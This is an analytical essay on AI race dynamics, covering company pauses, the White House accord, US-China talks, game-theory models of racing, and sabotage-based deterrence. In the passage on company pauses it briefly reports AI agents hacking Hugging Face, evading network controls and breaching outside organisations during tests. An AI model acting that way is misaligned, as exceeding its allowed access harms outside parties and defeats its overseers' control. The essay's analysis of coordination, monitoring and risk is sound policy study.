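Much AI development resembles germ-weapons research more than CFC production, because outsiders cannot easily see it. But training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a laboratory fermenter. There are also few countries to persuade. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a Korea Times column by Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect. A verified limit between the two governments would therefore cover about 90% of that capacity.

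Agreements to share information have a better record. The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border. They agreed quickly in large part because the convention did not require anyone to build fewer reactors.

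### What AI companies have done

Mengesha notes that several companies' safety policies contained firm commitments to halt or withhold a model if required safeguards were missing. Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha criticises a similar idea in an Anthropic proposal, which would let a developer lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without those safeguards.

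One would expect these conditions from a player in a trust dilemma, who holds back only if others do. The February change is therefore strong evidence that a company would not stop alone in a close race, but much weaker evidence about whether companies would stop together. The change also creates a new problem, because if every company has the same exemption, a close race exempts all of them at once.

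In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It followed a July public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei called for AI companies to have outside evaluators working inside them and to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

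The only specific promise from this exchange concerned the evaluators. Anthropic committed to them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This promise to share information is useful because an evaluator working inside a company could notice a secret acceleration. Neither company promised to slow development if the other did.

Both have nevertheless slowed some of their work. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August. It announced a wider pause in September when another agent got around its network controls. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, suspended external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training for several weeks.

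A pause costs a company money, so it is better evidence of willingness to slow down than an essay is. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart, and no rival promised to wait. The pauses are some evidence that a company will slow down after its own accident, but little evidence about whether it would slow down after another company's, which is what coordination would require.

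### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results.

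The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm also notes that the controls do not appear to apply to the rest of the industry, and cites commentators who doubt that they are strict or clear enough.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" have met by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so by February it should be possible to tell whether the signatories have kept the easiest part of the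 agreement.

Even perfect compliance would involve little coordination, though. The audit reports go to each company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to show them to its rivals or to train a smaller model. Mengesha's proposal is closer to coordination. Companies and governments would file plans in a public registry, stating what they would do in a given emergency. A developer could then see how its rivals intended to respond before deciding what to do itself. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

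Binding pressure on AI companies comes instead from the Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation into several of them under existing law on unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The commission's chairman has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

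### Washington and Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the current US-China AI dialogue in September. The two governments agreed to keep exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and promise the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese write "in."

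The channel would take the two countries from talking to sharing information, but most of the work still has to be done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

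*What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, calls for firmer rules, with agreed deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for a country that fails to report one. Such consequences would make the channel the first binding part of the two countries' relationship on AI.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", which surprised people who had heard him argue that regulation would help China win. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. According to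 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

The understanding extends one from November 2024, when the two countries agreed not to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Both agreements concern military uses of AI, so a country could keep to them while developing AI as fast as it liked. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the new agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead. His government further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit.

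United Daily News' *China–US AI Dialogue Takes the Stage* reported that both sides had confirmed the promised exchange for November 27th. On the 24th, Caixin's *What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026), by Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled. Abiri wants the two countries to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. A confirmed date does not show that the talks will produce a result, so a forecaster should not raise the probability of anything beyond dialogue until one of the governments publishes what the delegations agreed.

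| Event in 2026 | Degree | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new pause policy, February | Retreat from voluntary slowing by one company | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Dialogue | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, August and September | Slowing by single companies, without coordination | No; each decides when to resume |
| Amodei's essay and the replies, September | Dialogue, with a promise to share information | Only by reputation |
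| White House accord, September | Mostly internal checks | Only "morally" |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Dialogue, with shared information planned | No announced penalty |
| Military understanding and "joint guardrails", November | Dialogue | No written terms |

Nothing in the table is a verified limit, and no two rivals have slowed down together by agreement.

### A forecast without a number

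Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". This is an informed judgement, but it includes no probability or deadline. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities between 5% and 20%. The two-branch formula gives a total risk of between 25% and 29% if Chan meant something similar, and almost 30% if he meant 1%. His exact meaning hardly affects the total because all the plausible values are low.

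It would matter more for a forecaster who wanted to update the estimate later. She would need a question with checkable terms, such as "Will the United States and China, before 2029, bring into force a written agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI models and lets each inspect the other's data centres?" A question that asked only about "an agreement on AI safety" could resolve as yes if the two countries merely agreed to set up a hotline.

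### Vienna or Geneva

Miailhe finds the record hopeful. He points out that the Montreal Protocol grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no binding limits and provided only common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Within two months scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole, and two years later countries had a binding treaty. On this view, vague commitments like those of 2026 are to be expected at an early stage. The two governments agreed on an incident channel only two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and a president who had dismissed AI rules now talks of guardrails.

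Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says in VOA's report on the incident channel that any talks are harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue is worthwhile because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

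The disagreement is largely about whether weak agreements lead to strong ones. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol. The Biological Weapons Convention also began with a shared definition of what was forbidden, and its members have met in Geneva for decades, but half a century later it still has no inspectors. Ozone negotiators could measure the danger from the ground, and the industry had other products it could sell. AI negotiators have neither advantage yet. The summer's break-ins were alarming, but they did not show how likely a catastrophe is as clearly as the ozone hole showed that the layer was thinning. On balance, AI looks closer to the biological weapons precedent, at least until data centres can be reliably inspected.

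It is also possible to estimate how much the talks themselves should change anyone's mind. Take a forecaster who starts with a 10% chance of verified limits. Suppose that talks like those of 2026 would occur in 95% of the futures that end in verified limits, and in 60% of those that do not, since talking is cheap and popular. Bayes' rule then gives

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 15%

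and the total risk falls only from 27.5% to about 26%.

A trial inspection of a large data centre by the other country's experts would be far more informative. If the chance of one by the end of 2027 is 50% in futures that lead to verified limits and 2% in others, an inspection by then would raise the probability of verified limits from 10% to 74% and cut the total risk to about 12%. If 2027 ended without one, the probability of limits would fall to about 5%.

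## What "rational actor" means, and what changes when a rival may not be one

Race models predict what companies and governments will do by assuming that they are rational. That word usually covers four separate assumptions. The first is that each player chooses consistently, by ranking the possible outcomes and picking the action it expects to serve that ranking best. The second is that its beliefs about the danger are accurate. The third is that it acts as a single agent, although it may be a government facing an election or a company whose board and researchers want different things. The fourth is that the players' rationality is common knowledge, so each can rely on the others to reason as it does.

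Any of the conditions for rationality can fail while the others hold. A company that maximises its profits using a wrong estimate of the danger chooses consistently but has false beliefs. A government whose AI policy reverses after every election may be well informed, but it doesn't act as one agent. Two sensible companies may race because each suspects the other is reckless.

Even if all four hold, actors can still take far too much risk. Suppose three AI companies are each worth 100 and can each speed up their research. Speeding up earns a company 5 at once but adds a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. Each company expects to lose only 2 from its own decision, so it goes ahead. When all three do so, the chance of catastrophe is 5.9%, and each has accepted an expected loss of 5.9 in return for 5, though none has made a mistake. As in Gan's three-company race, each counts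 only its own share of the loss. If the three merged, the owner would compare a gain of 5 from each speed-up with an expected loss of 6 and decline. But the owner would accept for a gain of 7, since the merged company still ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else.

### How far two rational firms will go

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what prevents firms from stopping when they would all prefer to.

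Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is advancing, both face a hazard that depends on how far the leader has got. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The paper interprets this mainly as the extinction of the industry. The danger ends once both firms have stopped, so the model contains only transition risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, firms can slow down and speed up again as safety research progresses.

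One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has the firms compete for market share. With a set of numbers they use for it, a unit of progress raises a firm's profits at a proportional rate of

0.3 + the rival's market share

The 0.3 is growth in the value of the firm's own product, and the rival's share is what the firm can still win from the rival. The hazard is 0.2 × e^(0.4T), which starts at 0.2 and grows with the technology level T. If its rival has stopped, a firm continues as long as the gain exceeds the hazard.

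When the firms are tied, each has half the market, so the gain is 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 at a technology level of 3.5, which is the upper bound for any equilibrium. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and has no reason to continue, even though its rival has stopped. Each firm can therefore stop at 3.5 knowing that the other will follow.

The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started developing. Such a rival has little market share left to lose, so the firm's gain from continuing falls until it equals the hazard at a level of 1.9. In a real race, the last firm still developing always has at least this much to gain, so no equilibrium stops earlier.

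| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

The probabilities are calculated from the example's formulas. Acting together, the firms would stop at 1.0, because market share won from each other adds nothing to their joint profits. But they cannot carry out this plan without a binding contract, because once one firm has stopped for good, the other does better by continuing, and both know this. Either one firm stops early and the other continues to a point below the upper bound, or both stop at the upper bound. So two rational firms with perfect information run two to three and a half times the risk they would choose jointly.

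The bounds depend partly on the model's assumption that stopping is permanent, which means a firm that has stopped can't threaten to start again if its rival continues. Fudenberg and Koh expect that reversible stopping would allow such threats and could support the earlier, safer stopping point, but could also support races beyond the upper bound.

The other feature is that stopping ends the danger. If the hazard instead continues at the highest level reached, as with state risk, a firm stops when its proportional gain falls to

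growth of the hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

Suppose the discount rate is 10% and one more step would raise the hazard by one percentage point. At a hazard of 10%, the firm takes the step only if it raises profits by more than 5%. At a hazard of 90%, a gain of just over 1% is enough. Fudenberg and Koh describe firms facing the higher hazard as having nothing left to lose. A hazard that is higher but grows just as fast therefore prolongs the race, whereas in the main model a higher hazard shortens it.

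### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that when a rival stops, a firm learns of it only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

They study this in a simpler setting, with the profit formula from their pacing model (α for a firm's own progress, β for its rival's) and a constant hazard λ greater than α. If both firms could see everything, they would stop immediately. With delays, racing for ever is also an equilibrium if news arrives at a rate below

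r × α / (λ − α + β)

where r is the discount rate. Take α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 0.6 and r = 0.5. The formula gives a rate of 0.71, or an average delay of 1.4 units of time. If news takes longer than that on average, a firm that stops loses too much ground before its rival follows. Fudenberg and Koh's own illustration has a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, and there the delay has to average more than 15 units. Slow news matters less when the technology is more dangerous or the firms care more about the future.

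Faster news does not make the firms stop at the ideal moment, because each wants to stop second. But the firm that outlasts the other gains only the extra profit it earns before the news arrives. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions, the expected overshoot beyond the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the news delay.

### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has known that the other is rational. Now suppose that each firm is rational with probability p and is otherwise a type that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy". The probability p measures trust. The table applies their formulas to the numbers above and shows what each course of events is worth to a firm, per unit of its current profits.

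| What happens | Average delay 2 | Average delay 1 | Average delay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The rival stops now and the firm races until it hears | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.92 |
| The firm stops now and the rival races until it hears | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Both race for ever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and the rival never does | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Consider a plan for both firms to stop now. A firm could instead keep racing until it has proof that the other really stopped. If the rival turns out never to stop, waiting is better by 0.44, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74. If the rival is rational, waiting costs 0.18 at a delay of 2. The plan therefore holds only if

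0.18 × p ≥ 0.44 × (1 − p)

which requires trust of at least 71%. At a delay of 1 the cost of waiting is only 0.125, and the plan requires 78%.

A firm might also stop first without any plan, hoping that a rational rival will follow. At a delay of 2, stopping first is never worthwhile, because the firm gets 1.08 even if the rival is certain to follow, compared with 1.18 from racing. At a delay of 1 it is worthwhile if trust exceeds 81%, and at a delay of 0.5 if trust exceeds 58%.

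These requirements divide trust into three zones:

| Average delay | Low trust: every equilibrium ends in disaster | Intermediate trust: immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria | High trust: endless racing becomes rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 71% | above 71% | none |
| 1 | below 78% | 78% to 81% | above 81% |
| 0.5 | below 58% | none | above 58% |
| No delay | below 35% | none | above 35% |

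Faster news therefore has two opposite effects. It makes stopping first more worthwhile, because a rational rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof, which undermines a plan to stop together. For example, if two firms have 75% trust and the delay is 2, there is an equilibrium in which both stop at once if they are rational. At a delay of 1, that equilibrium disappears because each would wait for the other. Stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a delay of 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile, which gives the firms a reason to hold back again.

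In this example, if the delay is 2 and the rational firms stop together, the overall chance of disaster is 44%, which is the chance that at least one firm never stops. At a delay of 1, the chance of disaster is 100%. At a delay of 0.5, it is 57% if one firm plans to stop first and the other waits for news that the first has stopped. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, but a large one helps unless the firms would have stopped together anyway.

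Two rational firms can still race endlessly in the high-trust zone. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability of this is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds of rationality to the actual odds. At a delay of 0.5, that limit is 21% when trust is 75% and 2.3% when trust is 90%.

Restraint by rational firms also cannot remove the danger from firms that are not rational. If each firm is 90% likely to be rational, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two firms never stops, and a 41% chance with five. In this model a firm that never stops eventually causes a disaster, so the risk in any equilibrium is at least that high. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of faster detection destroying restraint, trust is only about 8%. There is then a 99% chance that at least one of the two firms never stops, so what rational firms do hardly changes the total risk.

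A rational rival can also have this effect if it underestimates the hazard, because, as in the pacing model, it may race whatever the other firm does. An estimate of trust should therefore include the chance that a rival sees less danger, which is probably much larger than the chance that it is irrational.

### Good intentions and independent mistakes

False beliefs cause trouble even among actors who care about everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who can each take a step that affects all the others. Each agent wants only the common good and acts on its own judgement. The paper shows that someone will take the step more often than is best, and calls this the unilateralist's curse.

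Suppose that a step is harmful and that each of n actors independently has a 5% chance of judging it safe. One mistake is enough, so the chance that somebody takes the step is

1 − 0.95^n

If each actor has a 5% chance of mistakenly taking a harmful step, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 23% for five actors and 40% for ten. If their errors are identical, the chance stays at 5% regardless of the number of actors. Real AI companies are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same research and hire from the same universities but run different tests. If five actors each face ten such decisions, and all their errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful step rises to 92%.

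The company that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor gives weight to what the rest of the group thinks. If the five actors took the step only when at least three judged it safe, the chance of a harmful step would fall from 23% to about 0.1%. But a vote helps only if the actors' errors are independent. If they all make the same errors, the chance is 5% with or without a vote. Shared tests and training therefore make it less likely that one company goes ahead alone by mistake, but they also make the industry's agreement weaker evidence that something is safe.

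A perfectly rational actor would correct for the curse by itself. Suppose that a step is as likely to be safe as harmful, and that each of five actors judges correctly 95% of the time. An actor that judges the step safe would normally be 95% confident. But its decision matters only if the other four hold back, which, if they act on their own judgements, means that all four judged the step harmful. The chance that the step is safe is then about 1 in 7,000, so the actor should hold back too. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are wrong to see the curse as a flaw in collective action by agents of every kind, because agents who know that they are fallible act more conservatively.

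That correction requires each actor to know how many others have looked at the question and what they would do. If a company develops a model in secret and then holds it back, its rivals can't learn from that decision. Each actor must also accept that its own tests may be wrong, which competition does little to encourage.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the remedy, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. This is a fair warning against applying the principle to every invention. The objection is weaker for steps that could cause extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a case in which independent judgement caused it.

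### When developers copy success

Another way to relax the rationality assumption is to use evolutionary game theory, in which players try strategies and copy whoever does well instead of calculating the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this to an AI race.

In Han and colleagues' model, developers compete in pairs for a large prize at the end of many rounds, with smaller rewards along the way. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. A conditional developer starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move. In the main version, the disaster affects only the developer that caused it, so p is not a probability of global catastrophe. They find that sharing the loss among the competitors doesn't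 change the results for a short race.

Every so often, a developer compares its results with another's and may copy it. The probability of doing so is

1 / (1 + e^(−b × difference in payoff))

where b measures how strongly success attracts imitation. With b at 0.1, a developer copies an equally successful one half the time, and copies one that earned 20 more 88% of the time.

When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the rewards along the way. Two safe developers share it, and so do two unsafe ones, but an unsafe developer always beats a safe one. Counting only the prize, and taking s as 1.5, a developer's average return per round is as follows, measured in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds:

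| Match | General formula | p = 70% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe against safe | s(1 − p) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | s(1 − p)/2 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

When p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33%, developers all do better if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe. But safety spreads by imitation only when it earns more on average than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers copy one another into unsafe development, even though they would all be better off if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation of a short race would do the most good there.

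Developers who copy whoever is succeeding can end up less safe or safer than rational ones, depending on the disaster risk and on whether the rational developers trust each other. At a disaster risk of 70%, two rational developers who trust each other would both stay safe, because each gets 0.50 that way and would get only 0.45 by being unsafe against a safe rival. Imitators would still drift towards unsafe work, because against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, unsafe developers average 0.34 and safe ones 0.25. At 80%, two rational developers who distrust each other may still race, since a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one, but a population of imitators spends most of its time being safe.

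As more teams join each race, the dilemma zone grows until no risk of disaster is high enough to make safety spread, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. If the prize is very far off, the rewards along the way outweigh it and safe strategies usually win. In some of those cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. But they measure welfare as the average benefit to the players, so their advice doesn't apply to a disaster that would mainly harm other people.

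*Both eyes open* (2023), which uses similar methods to study AI regulators, calls evolutionary game theory a useful first approximation because companies and regulators will probably spend some time learning which behaviour to copy. The approximation seems better for routine safety practice than for catastrophe. Han and colleagues' simulations have 100 players who can watch many races end. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and none of them can learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives. Unsafe companies would also look like the successful ones until the first disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes another assumption, that every developer is equally likely to meet every other.

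### What people do in a simulated race

Some evidence about behaviour comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the race to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what its facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they negotiate, choose policies and divide up their research effort, and can keep some of those choices secret. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

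Teams in the games rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. In one example, a company signs a treaty promising not to advance capabilities until safety research is complete, then keeps advancing them in secret. The side that was behind sometimes attacked the leading side to stop it from deploying.

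Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was. But no team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern. Facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about the danger, and in at least ten games more than half the players worked on AI development or governance.

The games also test the assumption that a state acts as one agent. The Chinese government and its technology company generally behaved like a single player without being told to, while American companies often worked behind their government's back. The game held an American election every two turns, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president often upset earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the Chinese side usually acted more consistently to reduce catastrophic risk than the American side. These results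 reflect how mostly Western players imagined the two countries, so they are weak evidence about the countries themselves. But repeated elections make an agreement less likely to last regardless of who plays the game. For example, an agreement with an 80% chance of surviving each election has only a 51% chance of surviving three.

The evidence has serious limits, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, decided what happened when players tried something unexpected, and wrote the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the exercise mainly for teaching, and many of the participants came from groups already interested in AI risk. The paper reports most findings with words such as "common" or "often" and without a count, so a forecaster can't calculate a rate of defection from them.

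Players' refusal to delay is also weaker evidence than it seems. The game ends soon after deployment, and teams win by meeting set conditions. A player who waits may lose the game, and a failed gamble does no real harm, so even a perfectly rational player might deploy. Real company heads would be risking their own lives and their families', but they would also have far more money and power to gain. The exercises give some evidence that people find it hard to hold back late in a race even when they are concerned, but weaker evidence of how often real leaders would fail to do so.

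### When irrationality lowers the risk

Departures from rationality can also make the world safer, and the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin* shows roughly how much. Suppose two fully rational firms would go to the upper bound, with a 78% chance of disaster. The other rows change only what one or both firms believe or are willing to do.

| Behaviour | Final technology level | Chance of disaster |
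|---|---|---|
| Both firms are rational and well informed | 3.5 | 78% |
| One stops at 1.7 out of excessive caution | 2.7 | 61% |
| One refuses on principle to develop the technology at all | 1.9 | 44% |
| Both believe the hazard is twice its true level | 1.7 | 39% |
| Both refuse on principle | 0 | 0% |

These probabilities come from applying Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the numbers in their example. One firm's refusal removes a competitor and also leaves its rival less market share to win, so the rival stops sooner. Still, a single conscientious firm cannot reduce the risk below 44%, and it gives up the lead to a firm without its scruples. If that firm is also more careless, the hazard itself may rise.

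If both firms exaggerate the danger, the risk falls more than if only one is cautious, because neither exploits the other's restraint. Public debate that makes everyone slightly too worried could therefore reduce the risk considerably, though people might stop listening if they later discovered the exaggeration. Underestimating the danger has an equally large effect in the other direction. If both firms believed the hazard was half as large as it really is, they would go on to a level of 5.2, and the chance of disaster would be 97%.

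Moral restraint is most useful when each side is waiting for the other to stop. In the example with a delay of 2, if both firms are certainly rational and each expects the other to race, neither will stop first, because stopping first yields 1.08 instead of 1.18. The race then continues until disaster strikes. A chief executive willing to accept an 8% lower payoff could end it, since the rival would stop on hearing the news. The chance of disaster would fall from 100% to about 55%, the chance that it strikes before the news arrives. If the rival were sure in advance that this executive would stop, it would stop at the same time and the risk would be zero.

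A reputation for unselfishness, or even excessive caution, is therefore valuable in an AI race. A reputation for recklessness, which some strategists have thought useful in nuclear deterrence, is harmful because it gives a rational rival a reason to keep racing.

Caution can do harm when a protective measure needs everyone's consent, because one overcautious party can block it. Suppose five governments must all approve a sound plan for inspecting data centres, and each independently has a 5% chance of judging it dangerous, perhaps because it fears the inspectors will spy. The plan then has about a 23% chance of failing, the same as the chance that at least one of five well-meaning actors takes a harmful step if each independently has a 5% chance of doing so.

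## Whether the threat of sabotage can replace agreement

A government that doubts its rival's restraint can also threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call a strategy built on such threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect a great power to sabotage any foreign project that is about to give one country overwhelming power, or that might escape its developers' control. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from attempting such a project.

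The strategy assumes that states can see a rival's bid for dominance in time, that they can disable it, that the rival will believe they would, and that the conflict will not escalate beyond control. It also requires governments to weigh costs and benefits and to expect the same of each other. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

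### How big a lead has to be

A state has much less reason to sabotage a rival if winning the AI race would not let the winner dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring such dominance. A country at capability level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep, because a rival that is behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its work. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, that AGI will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another.

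Hendrycks and Khoja think a short lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Katzke and Futerman's worry about losing control during a rapid advance, and add that no country would dominate if that happened. This risk is a good argument against racing, but it gives other countries an extra reason to sabotage the leader.

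Governments' beliefs matter more here than who is right. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. The speed of progress also matters, because China may not notice in time if it is too fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive lead if it is too slow. Delaney expects something in between, lasting months to years.

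### Seeing the bid in time

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that represents only his own views, David Abecassis tests this idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He thinks the line comes too late, since some people expect AI-driven AI research to move too fast for anyone to respond. Moving the line earlier creates another problem, because a model built for ordinary programming is also better at AI research. Developers could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

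Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. But vague lines work best when it is obvious that someone has crossed them. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas a research programme can look much the same from outside before and after AI takes over running it from people.

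Poor visibility can also produce false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance each year of making a secret bid, and that monitoring catches 90% of bids but also raises an alarm in 5% of years without one. Only 27% of alarms would be genuine. Over ten years without a bid, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would make 79% of alarms genuine.

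Inspections could bring that improvement, and MAIM predicts that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state has to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and add inspections later. That is possible, but the threats would then be most error-prone at the start, when the two sides have no agreed way to check a suspicion.

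### What sabotage can stop

Frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, and on fragile supply chains for chips. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states can disrupt it, and that defending it would take time a developer could otherwise spend racing. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay developers rather than defeat them. Developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the two sides often sabotage each other covertly and both carry on more slowly, though he admits the sample is small.

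Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without large data centres, and that sabotage can therefore only delay progress.

How reliable sabotage has to be depends on what else a country could have. Let W be the value of winning alone and N the value of mutual restraint, and suppose that a racer whose project fails gets nothing. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, a country facing a restrained rival does better to hold back when

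(1 − s)W < N

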